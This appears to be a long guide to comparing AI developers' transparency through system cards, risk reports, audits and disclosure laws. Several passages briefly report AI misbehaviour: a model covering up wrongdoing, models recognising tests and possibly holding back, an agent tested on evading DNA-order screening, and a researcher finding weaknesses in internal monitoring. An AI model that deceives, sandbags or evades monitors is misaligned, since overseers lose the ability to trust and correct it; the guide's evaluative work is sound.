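# How to assess and compare AI developers' transparency through published interpretability and audit disclosures

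## What AI developers publish about their models, and what transparency means here

AI developers are the companies and research groups that train large AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a document of test results with a new model. Some developers also publish research on how their models work inside, or release software for examining them. In this report, a disclosure is anything a developer makes public about its models or practices, and transparency is the extent to which outsiders can find out and check what a developer does.

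Outsiders rely on disclosures because they can see little of a developer's work for themselves. Anyone can question a commercial chatbot, but its training data, its failed tests and the discussions that led to its release stay inside the company. In their proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most outside assessments work from public information and public products. This information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders, including regulators, see even less of the models a company uses only internally, because they cannot query them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe developers giving AI research and engineering work to highly capable models under limited outside oversight.

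### Three kinds of material

In interpretability research, teams at AI developers and universities study a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. They write mostly for other researchers. In a typical paper, they take one behaviour, record the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input) and argue that some pattern in them accounts for the behaviour. Developers now also include such work in their release documents. About thirty pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview deal with the model's internals. The topics are destructive actions, two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing, and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested).

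An audit tool is software, model weights or trained components that outsiders can use to examine a model themselves, rather than relying on the results in a paper or report. Developers and independent laboratories make these tools, and a typical release consists of code, instructions and perhaps a trained model to practise on. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, has one model hold probing conversations with another and then grades the transcripts.

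Most of what developers publish reports pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before its release. Developers write these reports for customers, regulators, journalists and safety researchers at once, and they run most of the tests themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model sold with two levels of safeguards, reports that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations and outside testers ran the rest. A typical entry names a test, gives the model's score alongside those of earlier models and states the developer's conclusion in a sentence. For example, Anthropic reported scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where its threshold for a notable result was 0.80.

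### The documents and where they came from

Companies use overlapping names loosely for the documents they publish about their models. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as publishers of system cards, while Google favours model cards and Microsoft writes "Transparency Notes", which serve much the same purpose.

| Document | Who writes it | What it covers | When it appears |
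|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer | One model: intended uses, test data, results, known limits | With the model |
| System card (some developers call it a model card) | The developer | A model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards | With the model, sometimes with later corrections |
| Safety framework | The developer | Which risks the developer tests for, and what it will do at each level of risk | As a standing policy, with occasional new versions |
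| Risk report | The developer | All its models and safeguards together, with an overall judgement of risk | At intervals; Anthropic plans one every three to six months |
| Audit report | An outside party with non-public information | Whether the developer's claims hold, and how its systems and practices compare with a standard | After the audit, often with only a summary made public |

The model card came first. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, as a one- to two-page record to go with every released model. The team was worried because commercial face-recognition systems had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, which people discovered only once the systems were in use. The card was therefore meant to break test results down by group and list the model's intended uses and the uses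 it was unfit for. The team filled in example cards for two models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. The proposal exempted developers from describing their training data when they were unable to, and from revealing proprietary techniques.

Meta introduced system cards in February 2022. According to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), Meta argued that a product usually runs on several models together, and that the same image classifier does different jobs in a filter for harmful posts and in a system that recommends posts. NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, also compared the contents of companies' cards. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, to the half per cent, while its card for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's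 size nor its training method. The agency complained that readers cannot tell whether such gaps reflect an executive's decision or a fact about the system.

Model cards have grown much longer since then. Anthropic's June 2026 card is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong whose author admits to skipping parts. That is about 160 times the two-page limit in the original proposal. It is still unsettled what a card should contain. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting. They point out that the original model card has no dedicated section for safety evaluations and does not require developers to link each claimed ability to the benchmark, prompts and metric behind it.

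Separately, developers began publishing safety frameworks, which attach consequences to test results. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company judged the model to have reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the framework required safeguards even for internal use.

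Risk reports are the newest kind of document that developers publish. A system card covers one model, but the danger a company poses depends on all the models it runs and how well it secures them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the third version of the company's policy, therefore also covers its security controls and the models it uses only internally. The report gives each category of risk an overall judgement, such as "very low but not negligible".

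Full audit reports barely exist yet. Brundage and colleagues want them to state the audit's scope, how much confidence its conclusions deserve, the reasoning and the recommendations. They also want audits to cover the whole company, since a model can do harm even if it never goes on sale. The closest published work comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR staff read the unredacted text and other internal material, then published a synopsis of Anthropic's argument, comments on the redactions and an assessment, which found that the evidence was generally represented clearly. METR calls this a review, which is more accurate than "audit" because it judges only the case made in one document.

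### Much published, checkable, careful, safe

How much a company publishes, whether outsiders can check what it publishes, whether its safety practices are good, and whether its model is safe are four separate questions. A company can do well on any one of them and badly on another, but readers can easily jump from the first to the last without considering the two in between. The companies in the next few cases are invented.

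Halden publishes more about its model than Orrin does, but Orrin is more transparent because outsiders can check its results. Halden's 300-page model card charts ninety benchmark scores but omits the prompts, the number of attempts and the model version tested. Orrin's card is only eight pages long, but Orrin also posts the questions, the scoring code and access to the exact version it tested, so a graduate student could rerun all the tests in a week.

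Real disclosures tend to resemble Halden's. Wan (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of abilities and risks but are weak on method and reproducibility. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models whose weights anyone can download. The safety sections of their model cards often warn that the model "may generate harmful content" but give no test protocol or observed failure. When Dhar and colleagues filled in their own form for one such model, Qwen3-4B-Base, they could enter results on eleven capability benchmarks but nothing under safety.

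Tamar Labs publishes everything, including a log showing that it gave its safety team two days and released the model over their written objection. Outsiders can check all of it and confirm that the company was careless. Verrill tests for four months, hires outside specialists, delays the release to fix a fault, and then publishes a single page. Its practices are excellent, but a customer cannot distinguish it from a company that tested nothing.

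Good practice does not guarantee a safe model. Corvane follows every good practice but still ships a model that gives dangerous medical advice in a language nobody thought to test. Pim has never run a safety test, but the small model it sells for sorting invoices hurts no one because it can do so little.

Charnock and colleagues expect disclosure to improve developers' conduct, partly because companies want to look better than their rivals. Their evidence includes a finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and a case in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. The second case is persuasive, but it concerns access to internal systems, and the researcher could not have found the vulnerabilities by reading disclosures. A high transparency score is therefore weak evidence about a developer's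 safety practices and even weaker evidence about its model.

### From a test to "safe to release"

Someone tests a model, the developer publishes a summary of each result, and the developer then argues from those summaries that the model is safe to release. Information can be lost at every step.

Transparency can be lost before any test is scored, in the choice of what to test. The tested checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training, may differ from the released one. Anthropic ran most tests for the Fable 5.1 card on the final version. For some of the biological tests, however, it used scores from an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. This is sensible elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do in a test, but the scores describe a model that customers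 cannot buy. OpenAI likewise ran its main safety benchmarks on Astra without the surrounding safeguards that customers' requests pass through. Both companies state this openly, but a reader who misses the disclosure will misread the scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes asking developers directly whether the results came from a version other than the released one and whether anyone ran evaluations that went unreported.

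A test result depends on the grader, human or automatic, and on the set-up, either of which may be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring in one of its DNA-design tests may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not, and it plans to drop the test. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

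The developer then decides which results to publish and how to word them. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of how its model was being used. METR (2026), which had access to non-public material, found that the summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small, so a single answer mattered. Readers who saw only the summary would have had little chance of noticing the error. Smaller errors of this kind are common enough that developers now keep change logs. For example, Anthropic corrected its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publishing it, changing the effort setting at which the model had done best on one benchmark.

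The last step, from summaries to a conclusion, requires judgement and can leave out the most information. One test for the Fable 5.1 card measured the model's ability to run influence campaigns. A version without refusal training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Anthropic may well be right, but readers who see only the decision to release won't know that the result was open to dispute. The threshold for a risk can also change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce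 experts, so the same test result can meet one threshold but not the other.

A conclusion can be correct even if the published evidence doesn't adequately support it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but it based its agreement on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence.

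A finding of low risk does not determine whether a developer releases a model. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from Claude Mythos Preview remained low, but still decided not to make the model generally available, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic noted that its safety framework had not required this decision.

### What developers hold back

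Developers have good reasons to withhold some information, and the laws that now require them to publish allow for this. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Charnock and colleagues note that a precise account of how a company monitors its models would help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, evade the monitoring. They add that disclosing even the share of computing power a company gives to its internal models can reveal its strategy and might push rivals to speed up.

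The details most useful for checking a test result are often risky to publish. Full test transcripts let outsiders confirm the score and catch a bad method, but they may also contain hazardous information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes redaction, confidentiality agreements and restricting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries, or publishing after a delay, while trusted third parties see the rest. Anthropic did something similar with the pilot report, showing METR all the redacted text and asking whether the redactions were appropriate.

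Developers may also stay silent to avoid embarrassment, which is a worse reason, and they can cite the good ones as cover. Charnock and colleagues accept that their remedies cannot fully reassure a developer that fears its practices would look bad. When a report is redacted, outsiders need someone independent to have read the redacted text. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a redacted incident. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of such reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web covered this one.

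## Defining the comparison and collecting the documents

Information can be lost at every step between a test and a published conclusion, so an assessor (a buyer or researcher comparing developers) should define the comparison before collecting documents. Otherwise, they could easily compare one company's newest card with another's year-old card, or a filtered product with an unfiltered one.

### From a decision to a list of models

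The assessor starts by writing down, in one sentence, the decision the comparison will inform. A hospital group might ask which model should summarise its patient notes from next March. It then knows that it needs error rates on medical text and terms for handling patient data, and that it can skim most of a chapter on bioweapons. "Which developer is most transparent?" is too vague because it doesn't specify which models to compare or which documents to collect. A researcher could narrow it to whether developers report evaluation awareness, and would then need quite different chapters of the same documents.

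The assessor should next identify the exact product and version. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are a single model, like the 5.1 pair. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has the stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A refusal rate measured on one may therefore be wrong for the other. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) gives the identifier programmers use to call the model, claude-fable-5-2, and lists where it is sold, which includes Anthropic's platform and coding tool and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The assessor should record the identifier and the seller, since a cloud company may apply its own settings.

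Researchers can also be imprecise about versions. Stanford CRFM (2025), the centre behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, lists "Claude 4" and "Gemini 2.5" among the models it assessed, though both are model families. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) refers to "Claude 4.5" but cites the card for one member of that family, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The assessor should compare models released within a few months of one another, because disclosure practices and laws change quickly. California began requiring a public report with each new frontier model in January 2026, so a comparison between a model from December 2025 and one from February 2026 partly measures the effect of the law. If a developer released nothing in the chosen period, the assessor can use the model released closest to it and note the difference in dates.

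Even a well-matched set of documents becomes outdated. The thirteen models in Stanford's December 2025 index all came out in the first half of that year. By December, Mamirov and colleagues were downloading cards for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a buyer using the index that month was often reading about a model its developer had already replaced.

The last step is to set a cut-off date, after which new documents no longer count. A single date favours older models, which have had more time to attract corrections and outside reviews. One remedy is to also save the set of documents available thirty days after each release. That set would have included Anthropic's correction to its Fable 5 card, made two days after publication, and OpenAI's revision of Astra's health scores, made nineteen days after.

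### What to collect and how to record it

Developers keep these documents in scattered places. Of the five cards that Mamirov and colleagues cite, Google's was in a storage bucket, OpenAI's and Anthropic's were on file servers separate from the companies' main pages, xAI's was on a data site, and Meta's was a web page in its developer documentation. The launch announcement is usually a better place to start than the home page because it tends to link to the card.

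| Item | Where to look | What to note |
|---|---|---|
| System card or model card | Links in the launch announcement | Which version and safeguards each test used |
| Announcement and technical documentation | Developer's news and help pages; cloud sellers' pages | Release date, identifier, differences between sellers |
| Safety framework | Developer's policy pages | The version in force on the release date; reasons given for changes |
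| Risk report | Developer's policy pages | Models covered; redactions and the reasons for them |
| Interpretability research | Research pages, conference sites, chapters of the card | The model studied, which may be older or smaller than the one on sale |
| Audit tools | Code-hosting sites | Licence, last update, models the tool works on |
| Outside evaluations | The evaluator's own site; chapters of the card | Who could redact the text |
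| Index entries | The index's site | Whether the company or the index team wrote the entry |
| Summary of training data | Developer's legal pages | Date and model covered |

Outside evaluations are easy to miss because some appear on the evaluator's site and others inside the developer's documents. METR publishes some assessments of Anthropic on its own site, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a section-by-section review, that METR's report on the abilities of Mythos 5.2 is section 2.3.6 of Anthropic's card. METR's report should get its own line in the assessor's list.

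For the 2025 index, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, and the Stanford CRFM team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that writes its own report can include facts it has not published elsewhere. The assessor should count those facts as the developer's statements and note that they were not otherwise public.

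For every item, the assessor records the publication date, the date the model went on sale, any later edits and the model version covered. These dates often differ. A card published weeks after the model went on sale came too late to help the first customers, and the delay may also break a promise the developer made. The assessor also saves a copy, because a developer can replace a file without changing its address. Here is a record for one card, opened on December 5, 2026, for a buyer considering Fable.

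| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | System card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Developer | Anthropic |
| Product under comparison | Claude Fable 5.2, identifier claude-fable-5-2, bought through Amazon's cloud |
| Model release date | November 9, 2026 |
| Card's publication date | No later than November 11, 2026, when Mowshowitz reviewed it; take the exact date from the card |
| Later edits | None entered yet; compare the file with the saved copy on December 9 and again at the cut-off |
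| Version covered | One underlying model with two sets of safeguards; enter the version separately for each test |
| Parts to read | Biological threats (2.2), METR's report (2.3.6), alignment risk (2.4), cyber (3), safeguards (4), agentic safety (5) |
| Cut-off date | December 31, 2026 |

The open fields are deliberate. The model came out on November 9, but an assessor who entered that as the card's date would be guessing at information the record is meant to establish. The cut-off is also deliberate, because two more state laws take effect the next day.

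### What the law makes developers publish

Four laws bear on this material. In December 2026 California's and the European Union's are in force, and New York's and Illinois's are not.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | For the public | For a regulator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risk from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents |
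| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Much the same, plus a state list of large developers | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | Much the same, with machine-readable summaries; redacted audit reports from 2028 | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
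| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models apply since August 2, 2025 | Summary of training data; sometimes summaries of safety documents | Technical documentation on request; full safety documents from developers who signed the Code of Practice |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. By the time of release, any developer of such a model must publish a short report, which can be a system card, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and add summaries to the report of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the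 results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Under this law, a risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The hospital group therefore gets almost no information under this law about mistakes in patient summaries, bias or privacy. Developers can also choose whether to publish prompts, numbers of attempts, transcripts, interpretability research and audit tools. A large developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The accord that leading companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

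Some of what the law requires developers to report is never made public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The state exempts both kinds of report from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals of incidents. A lack of public incident reports is therefore not evidence that a company had none.

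The published documents may also contain redactions, for example to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the assessor should collect both. California's law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including voluntary ones, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size.

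Outsiders have a hard time knowing which models the law covers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), relays a clarification that this figure includes training done after the main run, which California also counts. If so, California did not require reports for most of that year's Claude models, and Anthropic published their cards voluntarily. A reply to the post points out that Fable and Mythos could still be above the threshold. The assessor cannot settle this from the outside, and should enter "coverage unknown" unless the developer has given a figure.

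California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a threshold ten times lower than California's, at 10^25 operations, for companies above a certain size.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) copies most of California's publication requirements nearly word for word. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator, and repeat violations can cost them three million dollars. The office can consider further publication requirements, so New York may later require more than California.

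The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to assess whether they have complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties. The auditor can see unredacted material. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. These could be the first regularly published audit reports on large AI developers, though they will cover compliance with the Act and won't certify that a model is safe.

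The start date for Illinois's duty to publish a report with each new model is less clear. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the filing with the state and the whistleblower duties under 2027. The Act sets no separate, later start date for the model reports, which favours 2027. But the reports are meant to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. The question may matter little in practice, because large developers will already have a framework for California.

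The law firm Steptoe considers the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models the closest existing legislation to California's, but the EU rules send much more of the information to regulators and customers. Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also keep technical documentation that regulators can request and give separate documentation to companies that build the model into their own products. Open-source models are partly exempt. A hospital group in Europe that builds its own tool on a model can therefore request information that the public does not get. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary for one of these models is not yet a breach.

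The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model, but they promise public summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. An assessor should check who has signed before treating a missing summary as a broken commitment.

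The American state laws may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws. It was only a draft in September, but it is a good reason to record what the law was on the cut-off date.

### Searching documents that share no vocabulary

None of these laws gives developers a common set of headings. Mamirov and colleagues examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and counted 947 different section names. After using software to group names with similar meanings, they found information on usage under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under 8. The Hugging Face cards presumably account for most of this variety, so the large developers' documents are probably more consistent than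 the total suggests.

The finding still means that a keyword search can't show that something is missing. Someone who searches for "intended use" will miss a section called "Applications". The Atlas has a category for "harmful manipulation", but according to Mowshowitz's outline, the Fable 5.2 card puts one of the relevant tests under malicious influence campaigns, in the chapter on agentic safety. A reader who searched for "manipulation", or read only the chapter on safeguards, could easily conclude that Anthropic hadn't tested for it.

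Before opening any card, the assessor should list several terms for each topic, then search every developer's documents for all of them. For resistance to misuse, the list might include "jailbreak", "red team", "adversarial", "safeguard" and "refusal". Names of well-known benchmarks are also useful, since developers change them less often than headings. The assessor should then read the table of contents and any chapter that might cover the topic. If a new term turns up in the third developer's card, the assessor should add it to the list and search the first two developers' documents again. This is tedious, but without it a developer whose vocabulary matches the assessor's will look more open. Illinois's machine-readable summaries should eventually help, although the Act does not prescribe a common format.

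### Coding what is missing

After the search, many cells in the comparison will still be empty. An empty cell can mean that the developer never did the work, that it did the work but kept the result private, that the question doesn't apply to this model, or that the assessor missed the answer. To tell these apart, the assessor can ask the following questions in order and stop at the first "yes".

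1. Is the question irrelevant to this model or developer? Enter "not applicable" and the reason.
2. Has the developer, or an outsider with inside access, stated that nobody did the work? Enter "not done" and cite the statement.
3. Is there evidence that somebody did the work but the result is not public? Enter "done but unpublished" and cite the evidence.
4. If none of these holds, enter "not found", with the date, the places searched and the search terms.

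"Not found" is the default because a lack of disclosure is compatible with all the other answers. Dhar and colleagues could enter nothing under safety for the model Qwen3-4B-Base, but its developer, Alibaba, may have run tests without reporting them. The right code was therefore "not found" rather than "not done", which always needs a source.

Redacted reports are a good source of evidence for "done but unpublished". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. An assessor who entered "not done" because the figures were unpublished would be wrong. METR describes the important redactions in a table, which shows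 which cells in the comparison to correct.

The Atlas uses fewer codes, and its automatic scoring applies a single label, "Absent", whenever the software found no relevant information. The 50 models it scored include vision models, and a model that only labels images would lose points for having no test of sycophancy (flattering users). A developer would lose the same points whether it never ran a test or the web search failed to find it.

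Before recording a test as "not found", the assessor should write to the developer. The reports California requires must include a way to contact the developer, and seven of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index were willing to submit reports on themselves. If the developer replies in private that it ran the test, the assessor should record it as "done but unpublished", because other outsiders still cannot see the result.

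The code an assessor chooses for an answer can reverse a ranking. Suppose an assessor asks three fictional developers ten questions about safety tests. Ansty's model handles only text, so the three questions about images and speech don't apply to it. Culver discloses that it skipped four of the tests.

| | Ansty | Brode | Culver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result published | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Not applicable | 3 | 0 | 0 |
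| Not done, as the developer states | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Done but unpublished | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not found | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Score if every gap counts as zero | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Score without the inapplicable questions | 86% | 70% | 50% |
| Score if a stated "not done" also counts as an answer | 86% | 70% | 90% |

Brode comes first if every gap counts as zero. Ansty overtakes it if the assessor drops the questions that don't apply. Culver moves from last to first if the assessor gives credit for admitting that a test never took place. Giving that credit seems right for a measure of transparency, since outsiders learn the answer, but it would be wrong for a measure of safety practice. Culver ran only six of the ten tests. Brode, which comes last for transparency under this scoring, ran at least seven and possibly all ten, so it may have done the most testing.

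## Reading the reports of pre-deployment evaluations

A developer gets the code "result published" for giving any result, even an unlabelled bar in a chart. To judge what the result supports, the assessor also needs to know how the developer obtained it. The checklist below has nine entries, roughly in the order a developer plans and runs a test. The assessor should fill out one checklist per test, since a card may describe one test fully and the next in half a sentence.

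### Nine entries for each test

The middle column describes one invented test of whether a model can help with laboratory work on viruses.

| Entry | Adequate | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone with a biology degree but no virology training uses the model to repair a failed protocol | "We evaluated biological risk" |
| Checkpoint | The version saved on March 3, which is the one on sale | The model's brand name |
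| Elicitation | Prompts by two virologists, web search allowed; prompts published with hazardous details removed | "Standard prompting" |
| Safeguards | Refusal training removed and filters off | No mention |
| Trials | 200 questions, five attempts at each | "Extensive testing" |
| Baseline | Virologists scored 31%, the previous model 41% | "A clear improvement" |
| Threshold | 50%, published in the previous model's card | "Below our level of concern" |
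| Result | 46%, with a 95% interval of 39 to 53% | A bar without a figure |
| Reasoning | The interval includes the threshold, so the developer acts as if the model had crossed it and keeps the biology filters on | "The model is safe to release" |

"Biological risk" is too broad for the threat entry, because a model can recite facts about viruses without being able to help anyone grow one. Anthropic separates known weapons from novel ones in its card for Mythos Preview. Its biology tests include expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Automated question sets take fewer resources than either, but they measure the threat less directly.

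Results in the same card come from the final snapshot with safeguards on, unless the text says otherwise. This saves space, but readers have to look for the exceptions, which fall in two of the most important chapters. Anthropic also used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards in the chapter on catastrophic risks, and it described some behaviour of earlier snapshots in the alignment chapter.

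An assessor who skips the safeguards entry can badly misread a result. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a test in which an AI agent tries to get around the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. SecureBio tested several variants of OpenAI's model. A variant with no biological safeguards refused none of the requests, and one with only the separate biological filters switched off refused 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused 100% with the filters still off. Every variant with full production safeguards also refused 100%. Because the variants shared one underlying checkpoint, a card could accurately list a refusal rate of 0%, 2% or 100% for "GPT-6.2 Astra", depending on the variant tested.

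Elicitation matters most when a score is low. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have recognised the test and held back, or the testers may not have tried hard to draw the ability out. The assessor should look in the report for the prompts, the tools the model could use and the number of attempts it had.

A score that would be mediocre in most exams can be well above the expert baseline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions, while the expert baseline is 21.6%. SecureBio calculated this score without the questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge, and customers would get less help with the safeguards on.

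The assessor needs a source for the threshold that is older than the result, such as the safety framework or the previous model's card. If a threshold first appears next to the score it applies to, the developer could have chosen it to fit the score. Some thresholds are too abstract for any single test to measure. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The Mythos Preview card therefore has a section on how the company applied this threshold. An adequate entry would include both the abstract threshold and the practical one.

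The last entry, the reasoning, should connect the results to the decision. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview was more capable in biology than its earlier models, but judged the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" because it considered its safeguards sufficient. That conclusion holds only if the safeguards work, so an assessor who wants to challenge it should examine the tests of the safeguards. Rechecking the virology scores wouldn't settle the matter.

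### Four published standards

Assessors can also borrow from longer checklists that researchers have published. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the context of a test, and uses "audit" for any formal evaluation, including one that a developer runs on its own model. An audit card covers who ran the test, what they tested and how, their access and resources, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Testers should justify their choices throughout, state their assumptions and limitations, and say when the result will expire, for instance after substantial further training.

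Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 against this template, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The reports scored highest on limitations, averaging 1.30, and on what the testers evaluated, averaging 1.25. They averaged 0.35 on access and resources, where 13 of the 20 gave no information and none scored 2. This item covers whether safeguards were on, so readers of most of these reports could not have filled in the safeguards entry above.

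Four of the reports came from Google DeepMind, and their average scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so one thorough report from a company doesn't guarantee that the next will be thorough. The scores measure only reporting, so a report disclosing that there was no review process, and justifying this, would get a 2 for review.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is narrower and more detailed. It has 28 criteria in six categories for reports of chemical and biological tests, with "gold standard" examples of good reporting. Developers can use it to write reports, and outsiders can use it to grade them. The first version focuses on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so an assessor needs other criteria for red teaming and uplift trials. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three model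 reports from spring 2025. All three came out before STREAM, so an item missing from them is a gap in the evidence but doesn't mean the developer broke a commitment.

The EvalCards form from Dhar and colleagues is much shorter. Developers enter the kinds of input and output they tested, the languages, and the metric and prompting method for each benchmark. The form has no field for the number of trials, a human baseline or a threshold, but it still exposes basic gaps. For OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, an open model, Dhar and colleagues could enter a safety score of 80.6 but no metric, so a reader can't tell what the score measures. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, six of the eleven capability results lacked a metric. They also want developers to name a team that handles challenges to a result and to publish timelines for its replies.

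*Evaluation Cards* is a separate project, despite the similar name. Its premise is that developers rarely adopt new forms, so its software collects results they have already published and flags what is missing. It also traces each score to the exact subset and metric behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" refers to the advanced questions in MATH-500, one of a larger family of mathematics tests.

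| Standard | Scope | Most useful for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit cards | Any formal evaluation | Testers' access, resources and independence | Refers readers elsewhere for the details of each test method |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Detailed grading against worked examples | Other risks and other kinds of test |
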